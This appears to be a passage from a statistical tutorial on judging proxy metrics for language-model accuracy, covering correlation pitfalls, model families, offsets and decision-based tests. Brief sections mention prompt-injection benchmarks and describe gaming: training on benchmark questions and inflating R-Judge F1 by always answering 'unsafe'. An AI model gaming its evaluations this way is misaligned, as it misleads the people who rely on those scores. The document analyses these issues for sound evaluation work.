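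Part of the drop may come from noise in the human ratings. SummEval's 16 systems make 120 pairs, and only about 24 of these were within half a point. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 agreed with people on about 13 of the 24. The human ranking was also unstable, with a tau of at most about 0.85 between rankings from two random sets of documents. According to the study itself, there may be too few ratings to settle the order of close systems.

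Kobayashi and colleagues ran a moving-window check like the one on the translation data, this time on 12 grammar correction systems. Across all 12, the edit-based metric M² had an r of 0.79 with ratings of the edits. For most metrics, r swung between positive and negative in windows of four systems and was steadier in windows of eight. SOME, a metric trained on human ratings, had an r of 0.89 across all 12 systems and held up best in the small windows.

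The swings could again be chance, since two unrelated, normally distributed variables are equally likely to give any r between −1 and 1 when there are only four points. The difference between metrics is better evidence, because all of them were tested on the same windows and the correlation stayed high for some.

In a newer example, Dai and Fan repeated their counting test on 16 models with 11 kinds of items and separators. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the results, while noise and the interaction between model and item type accounted for 18%. Among six models whose results lay within a factor of three, the share from differences between models fell to 39%, and the share from interaction and noise rose to about 31%.

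The expected correlation between two versions of the test that use different items is the model's share divided by the sum of the two shares. This is 0.77/(0.77 + 0.18) = 0.81 for the wide set and 0.39/(0.39 + 0.31) = 0.56 for the narrow one. So among similar models, scores on the counting test would predict scores on even another version of the same test only moderately well.

One can check this by recomputing the coefficient on pairs of models that are as close in accuracy as those the proxy will be used to compare. If there are too few such pairs, the proxy is untested for that use.

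### Pooling families can reverse a relationship

Model families complicate the counting of observations, as the section on small samples explained, but they can also change the sign of the relationship between the proxy and accuracy. Suppose three developers each release three versions of a model, each with more fine-tuning than the last, and that fine-tuning makes the models more confident and slightly less accurate. The proxy is average confidence.

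| Family | Average confidence | Accuracy (%) | r within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50, 52, 54 | 44, 42, 40 | −1 |
| Y | 70, 72, 74 | 64, 62, 60 | −1 |
| Z | 90, 92, 94 | 84, 82, 80 | −1 |
| All nine models | | | 0.98 |

Across all nine models, r is 0.98, rho is 0.80 and tau is 0.50. The proxy correctly orders all 27 pairs of models from different families but reverses all nine pairs from the same family. It would therefore work well for a buyer choosing between developers, but a developer using it to choose between versions of its own model would pick the worst one every time.

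Saccenti gives the algebra behind such reversals. The numerator of r for merged groups is the sum of a part from within the groups and a part that depends only on the differences between their averages. Here the parts are −24 and 2,400, so the relationship within families barely affects the total.

Real scores can behave like this too. Wang and colleagues published the results of 18 models on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the data it reads, along with the accuracy that developers reported on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Computing rho from these scores gives:

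| Models | rho between InjecAgent and GPQA |
|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.29 |
| OpenAI (6) | −0.76 |
| Meta (3) | −0.50 |
| Mistral (3) | 1.00 |

None of the coefficients within families is significant. Three models fall into perfect or exactly reversed order a third of the time by chance, and with six models, rho must reach about 0.89 to be significant. The six OpenAI models also score close together on InjecAgent (0.87 to 0.94), so noise could explain much of their order. But the table doesn't support using the overall coefficient of 0.29 to choose between two models from one developer.

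The mix of models can also create a correlation that disappears when more models are added. Early in their study, Wang and colleagues found a rho of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, rho was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a rho of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave coefficients from −0.22 to 0.39.

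To check for a reversal, the researcher can color the points in the scatter plot by family. They can also compute a within-family correlation by subtracting each family's average from its models' scores and correlating the differences, which gives −1 in the example. Estimating the averages uses up information, so with nine models in three families, Fisher's standard error is 1/√4 instead of 1/√6. A useful estimate therefore needs several families with several models each.

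### Offset and scale

Correlation ignores how far apart the two scores are. Take four models and three small benchmarks that each stand in for a large one:

| | Scores of the four models | r, rho and tau | Average error (points) | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the large benchmark | 50, 60, 70, 80 | | | |
| Small benchmark 1 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Small benchmark 2 | 62, 72, 82, 92 | 1 | 12 | 0.63 |
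| Small benchmark 3 | 60, 65, 70, 75 | 1 | 5 | 0.77 |

All three benchmarks have perfect coefficients. But someone who needs a model with at least 75% accuracy and relies on benchmark 2 would accept the third model, which has only 70%. On benchmark 3, every improvement looks half as large as it is.

The last column is Lin's concordance coefficient, which lowers the correlation for differences in average and spread:

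concordance = 2s_xy / ( s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)² )

where s_xy is the covariance of the two scores and s_x² and s_y² are their variances. It reaches 1 only if the two scores are equal for every model. It is useful when the proxy is supposed to give the accuracy itself, as with a small benchmark that replaces a large one. For a loss or a confidence score on another scale, it would penalise differences that don't matter.

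Medical researchers face the same question with insulin sensitivity. The reference method requires hours of infusions, so they use formulas based on a blood sample and usually judge a formula by its correlation with the reference. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, argue that correlation isn't enough. A constant difference between the two methods is harmless because nobody expects them to give the same number, but a difference that changes over the range can mislead. If the formula gives values that are too low for people with low sensitivity and too high for people with high sensitivity, it can show a significant difference between two groups where the reference method shows none.

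A proxy's offset can also vary between model families. Suppose a small benchmark overstates the accuracy of one family by 8 points because its prompt format suits that family, and is correct for the others. Across models with accuracies from 30% to 90%, r would still be high. But the proxy would rank a model from that family above any model from another family that is less than 8 points better. Plotting the prediction errors against accuracy, with the families marked, shows both kinds of varying offset.

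Rudvik and Månsson also found that studies disagreed about which of two popular formulas, HOMA-IR and QUICKI, correlates better with the reference. Each formula can be converted into the other by a transformation that reverses the order, so rho and tau change only in sign, while r can also change in size. Loss and perplexity are a similar pair in language modelling, since perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For the five losses in the first section, replacing loss with perplexity moves r from −0.88 to −0.84 and leaves rho unchanged. This difference in r doesn't show that loss is the better proxy, because both are the same measurement on different scales.

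It also helps to check repeatability by measuring the same subject twice under the same conditions. For a model, this could mean running the proxy again with a new random seed. If two runs differ by 3 points, a 2-point lead on the proxy isn't a reason to prefer a model, however high the coefficient was.

### When the proxy becomes a target

So far, developers have used the proxy only to measure models. Once they use it to choose or train models, its errors also affect which models they choose and what those models learn.

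Choosing among candidates by proxy score is the milder case. Suppose r is 0.80, both scores are normally distributed, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points among the candidates. The candidate with the highest proxy score out of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, but only 0.80 × 1.54 = 1.23 above it in accuracy. That is a gain of 4.9 points, compared with 6.2 if the proxy tracked accuracy perfectly. For the best of 100, the gain is 8.0 points, compared with 10.0. Choosing this way is still much better than choosing at random, but part of the winner's lead on the proxy is luck, and that part grows with the number of candidates.

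Training can do more damage because it can raise the proxy without raising accuracy. Suppose a small public benchmark tracks accuracy well across six models. The developers of the three weakest then train on its questions, which adds 18 points to their proxy scores and nothing to their accuracy:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 52 | 54 | 61 | 64 | 71 | 74 |
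| Proxy score before | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Proxy score after | 68 | 73 | 78 | 65 | 70 | 75 |

Pearson's r falls from 0.99 to 0.15 and tau from 1 to 0.20. If all six developers had done the same, every score would have risen by 18 points and r would still be 0.99. Recomputing the correlation would not have revealed the problem, but predictions from the old line would all have been about 18 points too high.

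Wang and colleagues measured how much room one safety benchmark leaves for this. R-Judge shows a model records of what an AI agent did and asks whether each was safe. Its main score is F1, which combines two shares: how many of the records called unsafe really are (precision), and how many of the unsafe records the model catches (recall). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

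F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than the constant answer, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model best at recognising safe records, o3-mini, scored 0.70, barely more than the constant answer.

Across 20 of the models, F1 also had a rho of 0.76 with accuracy on MMLU, high enough by the standards of earlier sections to make it look like a good proxy for general knowledge. But a developer could raise a weak model's F1 above that of several others by training it to answer "unsafe" more often, without teaching it anything. Wang and colleagues calculated the score for always answering "unsafe" but did not train a model to exploit it, so their result shows only that the exploit is possible. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model judges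 correctly, prevents this particular exploit because always answering "unsafe" then scores only 0.50.

A correlation can also change when developers alter the property that the proxy is meant to track. In *Safetywashing*, models' general capability correlated with knowledge that could help someone build weapons, with a rho between 0.81 and 0.88 depending on the field. A commenter on the summary pointed out that this correlation could reverse if developers start removing such knowledge from their strongest models. Someone using general capability as a proxy for dangerous knowledge would then flag the wrong models.

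Before adopting a proxy that others will try to raise, a researcher can work out how trivial strategies would score on it, such as always giving the same answer, always claiming full confidence or writing very long answers. After each round of training, they can measure the accuracy of a few models and compare it with what the earlier relationship between proxy and accuracy predicted. If the proxy has risen by 10 points and accuracy has risen by 1 instead of the predicted 8, the training has mostly improved the proxy.

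## Testing the proxy on the decision it will serve

A coefficient summarizes a whole set of models in one number, but the person using the proxy makes a particular choice, often among a few of the best models. The most direct test is to rehearse that choice on models whose accuracy is already known and count what goes wrong. What to count depends on the choice:

| Use of the proxy | Measure |
|---|---|
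| Choosing between two models | Pairwise accuracy, on pairs as close as the real ones |
| Picking the best of many | Top-k overlap, or the accuracy lost by trusting the proxy |
| Predicting an accuracy | Prediction error, on models that played no part in building the proxy |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k most accurate models that are also among the proxy's top k. The accuracy lost is the difference in accuracy between the best model and the one the team chooses.

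### A high rho that misses the best model

Two proxies rank ten invented models, with 1 for the highest score:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 84 | 76 | 75 | 74 | 73 | 68 | 66 | 63 | 60 | 55 |
| Rank on proxy 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank on proxy 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

| Measure | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
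|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Pairs in the right order | 41 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| Overlap of the top three | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Accuracy lost by taking the first choice | 8 points | 0 points |

Proxy 1 scores higher on both coefficients and on pairwise accuracy, but it ranks the best model fifth. Proxy 2 reverses the order of the five weakest models, which doesn't matter to a team that wants only the best one.

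The loss also depends on how the team uses the ranking. If the team can run the full test on proxy 1's top five models, it loses nothing, because A is among them. If it can test only the top four, it still loses 8 points.

The problem can be even harder to see in larger sets of models. If a proxy ranks the best of 20 models sixth and keeps the others in order, the squared rank differences sum to only 30, and Spearman's rho is 0.98.

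### Choosing between two candidates

Developers face this kind of choice when they compare two collections of training text. Training a large model on each would cost too much, so they train a small model on each and pick the collection whose small model does better on a benchmark. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on 25 collections, which make 300 pairs. It measured decision accuracy, here the share of pairs that the small models put in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. The paper shows that, without ties, decision accuracy is Kendall's tau on another scale, using the conversion given in the first section.

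They also looked for a way to tell in advance which benchmarks would work, and defined two quantities:

- Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest score among the models, divided by their average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by that model's average score.

If scores range from 40% to 46% across models and one model's score varies by 0.5 points between checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6/0.5 = 12.

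Across benchmarks, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone tracked decision accuracy. The table compares each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, a form of loss that measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The ratios are for the 1-billion-parameter models, and the decision accuracies are for using 150-million-parameter models to predict how those larger models rank.

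| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 74% | 14.9 | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% | 48.0 | 80% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |

For Minerva MATH with its usual score, tau is 0.02. The ratio of 1.9 suggests that tau is this low because the models' scores are too close together for the amount of noise, rather than because small models are useless for choosing training text for mathematics. Some of that noise is easy to remove. When Heineman and colleagues averaged each model's last few checkpoints, decision accuracy for the average of 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

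Decision accuracy uses the same score for the small and the large models, so the 90% for bits per byte on Minerva MATH means that small models predict the order of large ones by bits per byte. It doesn't show that they predict the order by number of correct answers. The target models are also small by current standards, and the ranking of the collections could change again at larger sizes.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, compared models of equal size, which excludes easy comparisons between a large and a small model. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by changing the training objective and text. They fine-tuned each variant on three kinds of task and checked which proxies predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 pairs.

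One proxy was perplexity, inverted so that higher should mean better. Another was the variant's score on retrieval tasks (answering questions from supplied documents) with five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The third was a classifier that combined five proxies. To test it fairly, Zeng and colleagues fitted it on pairs from 30 variants and tested it on pairs from the other 20, repeating this with 20 random splits. The average shares of test pairs in the right order were:

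| Proxy | Commonsense reasoning | Retrieval tasks | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31% | 37% | 33% |
| Score with worked examples | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Classifier | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Perplexity ordered only 33% of the 1,225 pairs of model variants correctly for commonsense reasoning, which is worse than chance and gives a tau of −0.34. Reporting the absolute value, 0.34, would have made perplexity look like a weak but usable proxy. The negative correlation probably has to do with the training objectives. Some variants were trained to fill in missing stretches of text, which is poor practice for predicting the next token but may be good preparation for fine-tuning.

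The classifier's 75% corresponds to a tau of 0.50, but its accuracy varied widely with the gap between the two models in a pair. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs into fifths by how far apart the models were after fine-tuning. The classifier was right about 90% of the time in the most distant fifth but only about half the time, no better than chance, in the closest. A developer testing small changes to a training recipe would mostly face close pairs, where the proxy is no help. Noise in the fine-tuned scores can also decide the order of two nearly equal models, so we can't tell from this study how much of the failure is due to the proxy.

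### Picking the best of many

A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and developers build one by training an existing language model further. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) asked which existing model makes the best starting point. They turned 40 models into reward models and measured how often each preferred the better of two answers. Then they checked whether 33 common benchmarks could have predicted the results.

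Several benchmarks had both an r and a rho of 0.8 or more with the final score but poorly matched the top of the final ranking. Ahrabian and colleagues kept only benchmarks that shared at least two of the top five models and seven of the top ten with that ranking. Even among these, they judged the overlap at the top too low for choosing a model.

Their published scores for one of two training methods make it possible to work through an example with an even simpler proxy, the number of parameters. Its rho with the final score is 0.80 across the 40 models. The top five are:

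| Place | By parameters | By final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falcon3-10B (85.9) | Gemma-2-9B (88.1) |
| 2 | Gemma-2-9B (88.1) | Qwen2.5-7B (86.5) |
| 3 | Yi-1.5-9B (83.5) | Falcon3-10B (85.9) |
| 4 | Gemma-1.1-7B (79.7) | Llama-3-8B (84.3) |
| 5 | Gemma-7B (78.8) | Tulu-3-8B-SFT (84.2) |

The lists share only two models, and Gemma-7B actually ranks 17th. Much of the correlation comes from models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which nobody looking for the best reward model would consider. Among the 19 models with more than 7 billion parameters, rho is 0.54.

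Overlap counts a near miss as a complete miss, so it can make a proxy look bad even when using it loses little accuracy. For example, picking the largest model gives a score of 85.9 instead of 88.1, a loss of 2.2 points. Overlap also needs a random baseline. A random ranking of 40 models would share 12.5% of the top five on average, and 75% of the top 30, so high overlap at a large k means little.

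Ahrabian and colleagues also combined four benchmarks and the parameter count into one prediction. For the top five to ten models, this raised the overlap by an average of 18% over the single benchmark that correlated best. They chose the settings by cross-validation (testing on each tenth of the models after fitting on the rest), but then fitted the final formula to all 40 models and measured the overlap on the same 40, so the gain on new models could be smaller. The models are also related, with 11 from the Qwen series and three that are successive training stages of one Tulu model.

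A proxy that can't identify the best model may still shorten the list of candidates. In the study of fine-tuning, the classifier's top seven or eight models always included the best one. With 20 models in each test set, fine-tuning only those would save more than half of the runs. The developer could not have told from a tau of 0.50 how long the shortlist needs to be.

### Predicting for models and tasks left out

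Predictions look more accurate on the models used to fit them. In the earlier example of six models on a curve, the line fitted to all six overestimated the strongest model's accuracy by 13 points. A line fitted to only the other five, where r is 0.92, overestimates it by 27 points. The 27-point error is the relevant one for a team predicting the accuracy of its next, stronger model.

The models left out should differ from the rest in the same way that future models will. A team that plans to use the proxy on a new developer's models should leave out one developer at a time, while a team that plans to use it on stronger models should leave out the strongest.

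This matters more as the proxy gets more complicated. Bowyer and colleagues predict a full benchmark score from a few of its questions. They use known models both to select the questions and to fit the prediction, so they report errors on separate test models. Their method had the smallest errors when they fitted it on 30 or 50 models, but it did poorly when they used very few.

Patel and colleagues left out benchmarks. In each of 15 rounds, they chose or fitted a proxy on four of their six benchmarks and tested it on the other two. They also calculated what someone could achieve by choosing with the answers to all six in hand:

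| Proxy | Mean rho on the two benchmarks left out | Mean rho when chosen using all six |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 | |
| Best single proxy of 80 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Best combination of three | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Combination of all 80 | 0.81 | |

Choosing and testing on the same benchmarks raises rho by 0.08 to 0.10, and a researcher who did this would have reported the increase as real. If the scores were normally distributed, a rho of 0.81 would mean that the proxy puts about 81% of model pairs in the right order, and a rho of 0.36 would mean about 62%.

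The test shows that the combination carries over to new benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about new models, because 60% of the models ranked in each round had also been used to fit the combination. The mean rho also doesn't show how often the proxy's top-ranked model was the best one. The models range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, a much wider range than most teams choose from.

A second experiment tested 80 proxies on the same 25 collections of training text as *Signal and Noise*. The best proxy ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly while using about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power needed to train the target model. Because it was singled out for its results on these collections, its accuracy on others is probably somewhat lower.

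Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of one 7-billion-parameter model's training run and used them to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. Predictions from the proxy had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from computing power.

On HellaSwag, all three curves explained more than 90% of the variation during the first 80,000 steps, a correlation above 0.95. At the end of training, the proxy's prediction was off by 0.3 points and the loss-based prediction by 9.4. The early correlations did not predict this difference. But the proxy had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, and each error is from a single prediction for one model, so a different training run could change the order.

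A small prediction error proves less when the target score is noisy. Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from smaller ones and found relative errors of around 2 to 3% on four benchmarks. On these benchmarks, the larger model's own scores varied by different amounts between its last checkpoints. If a score moves by 2% from one checkpoint to the next, a prediction within 1% of the final score is partly luck.

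### Choosing a proxy when the errors are shared

When the proxy and the target come from the same data, they share some errors, as in the earlier example of a small benchmark whose questions also count toward the full score. Provenzano (2026) found in *The Noise Is the Signal* that estimating the shared error and subtracting it to correct for this can make the choice of proxy worse.

The data come from 262 randomized experiments on a consumer website, not from language models. Each experiment compared a changed version of the service with the existing one. The target was the effect on profit up to four weeks after the experiment, and the candidate proxies were 69 faster metrics. Each experiment is one data point, pairing its estimated effect on a proxy with its estimated effect on profit. Because both estimates come from the same customers, a few big spenders who land by chance in the group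 that gets the changed version can raise both. The observed covariance is then the true covariance plus the covariance of the errors.

Provenzano uses two example proxies to illustrate the problem. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the target and a shared error of 1.0. For proxy B, these values are 0.8 and 0.4. The observed covariances are therefore 2.0 and 1.2, which correctly ranks A ahead of B. Subtracting the shared error leaves 1.0 and 0.8. The order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, while the noise from having a limited number of experiments stays the same. The researcher would need sixteen times as many experiments to find the right order as reliably.

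In simulations based on the company's data, the methods compared as follows:

| Treatment of errors | Proxy pairs in the right order | Share of the true top five found | Loss in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82% | 67% | 0.012 |
| Correct for noise in the proxy only | 85% | 52% | 0.041 |
| Subtract all shared error | 65% | 21% | 0.133 |

The last column is the difference in average true correlation between the best five proxies and the five the method picked. Correcting for noise in the proxy gives the best order overall, but making no correction works better for picking the top five. A researcher who looked only at pairwise accuracy, or only at tau, would have chosen the wrong method for making a shortlist. Another method estimated the true correlations with almost no bias but put only 72% of pairs in the right order.

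The shared error helps here because proxies closely tied to profit among individual customers also tended to track profit across experiments, with a rho of 0.65 between the two. When Provenzano removed all shared error from the simulated data, the uncorrected method fell from 82% to 60% and most of the corrections did better.

In the test that scores the chosen proxy, however, shared error only inflates the result. Provenzano ranked the proxies on half of the experiments and used the other half to measure the profit from decisions based on each one. The rank correlation between that ranking and the profit was 0.25 when the decision and the profit came from different customers, and 0.56 when they came from the same ones.

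Shared error can be worth keeping when ranking many proxies on limited data, but the final test needs separate data, which for language models would mean separate test questions for the proxy and for accuracy. The evidence for keeping shared error comes from only one company, and the differences between methods on the held-out experiments were too small to be individually significant. Whether shared questions carry similar information about proxies for accuracy is an open question.

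### What a decision test costs

Decision measures need many models, and the number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Proxy 1 in the first example got 41 of 45 pairs right, or 91%. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 4.2 points. But all four mistakes come from misplacing model A, so the pairs are not independent.

The jackknife takes this into account. It removes each model in turn, together with all its pairs, and recomputes pairwise accuracy:

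| Model removed | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| A | 36 of 36 |
| Any one of B to E | 33 of 36 |
| Any one of F to J | 32 of 36 |

With aᵢ for the result without model i, and ā for the average of these results, the standard error is

√( (n − 1)/n × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

which is 9.7 points here, more than twice as large. If the models come in families, the researcher should remove whole families instead.

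The same correction applies to the fine-tuning study. A test set of 20 variants has 190 pairs. If these were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 75% would have a 95% interval from 69% to 81%. The approximation for tau from the section on small samples gives 61% to 85%. By that approximation, estimating a pairwise accuracy of 80% to within about 5 points requires around 73 independent models. Restricting the test to the closest fifth of the 190 pairs leaves only 38.

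Top-k measures depend on even fewer models. Each set has only one best model, so checking whether the proxy picked it gives a single yes-or-no result. A researcher with 40 models can get a steadier estimate by drawing many random sets of ten and averaging the accuracy lost by following the proxy. But the sets share models, so even a thousand draws provide evidence from only 40 models.

None of these measures will be precise with only ten models, but it is still useful to list the wrong choices each proxy leads to and the accuracy lost with each one. Proxy 1 leads to four wrong choices, which would lose 8, 9, 10 and 11 points of accuracy. Proxy 2 leads to ten, all among the five weakest models, which would lose 6.4 points on average.
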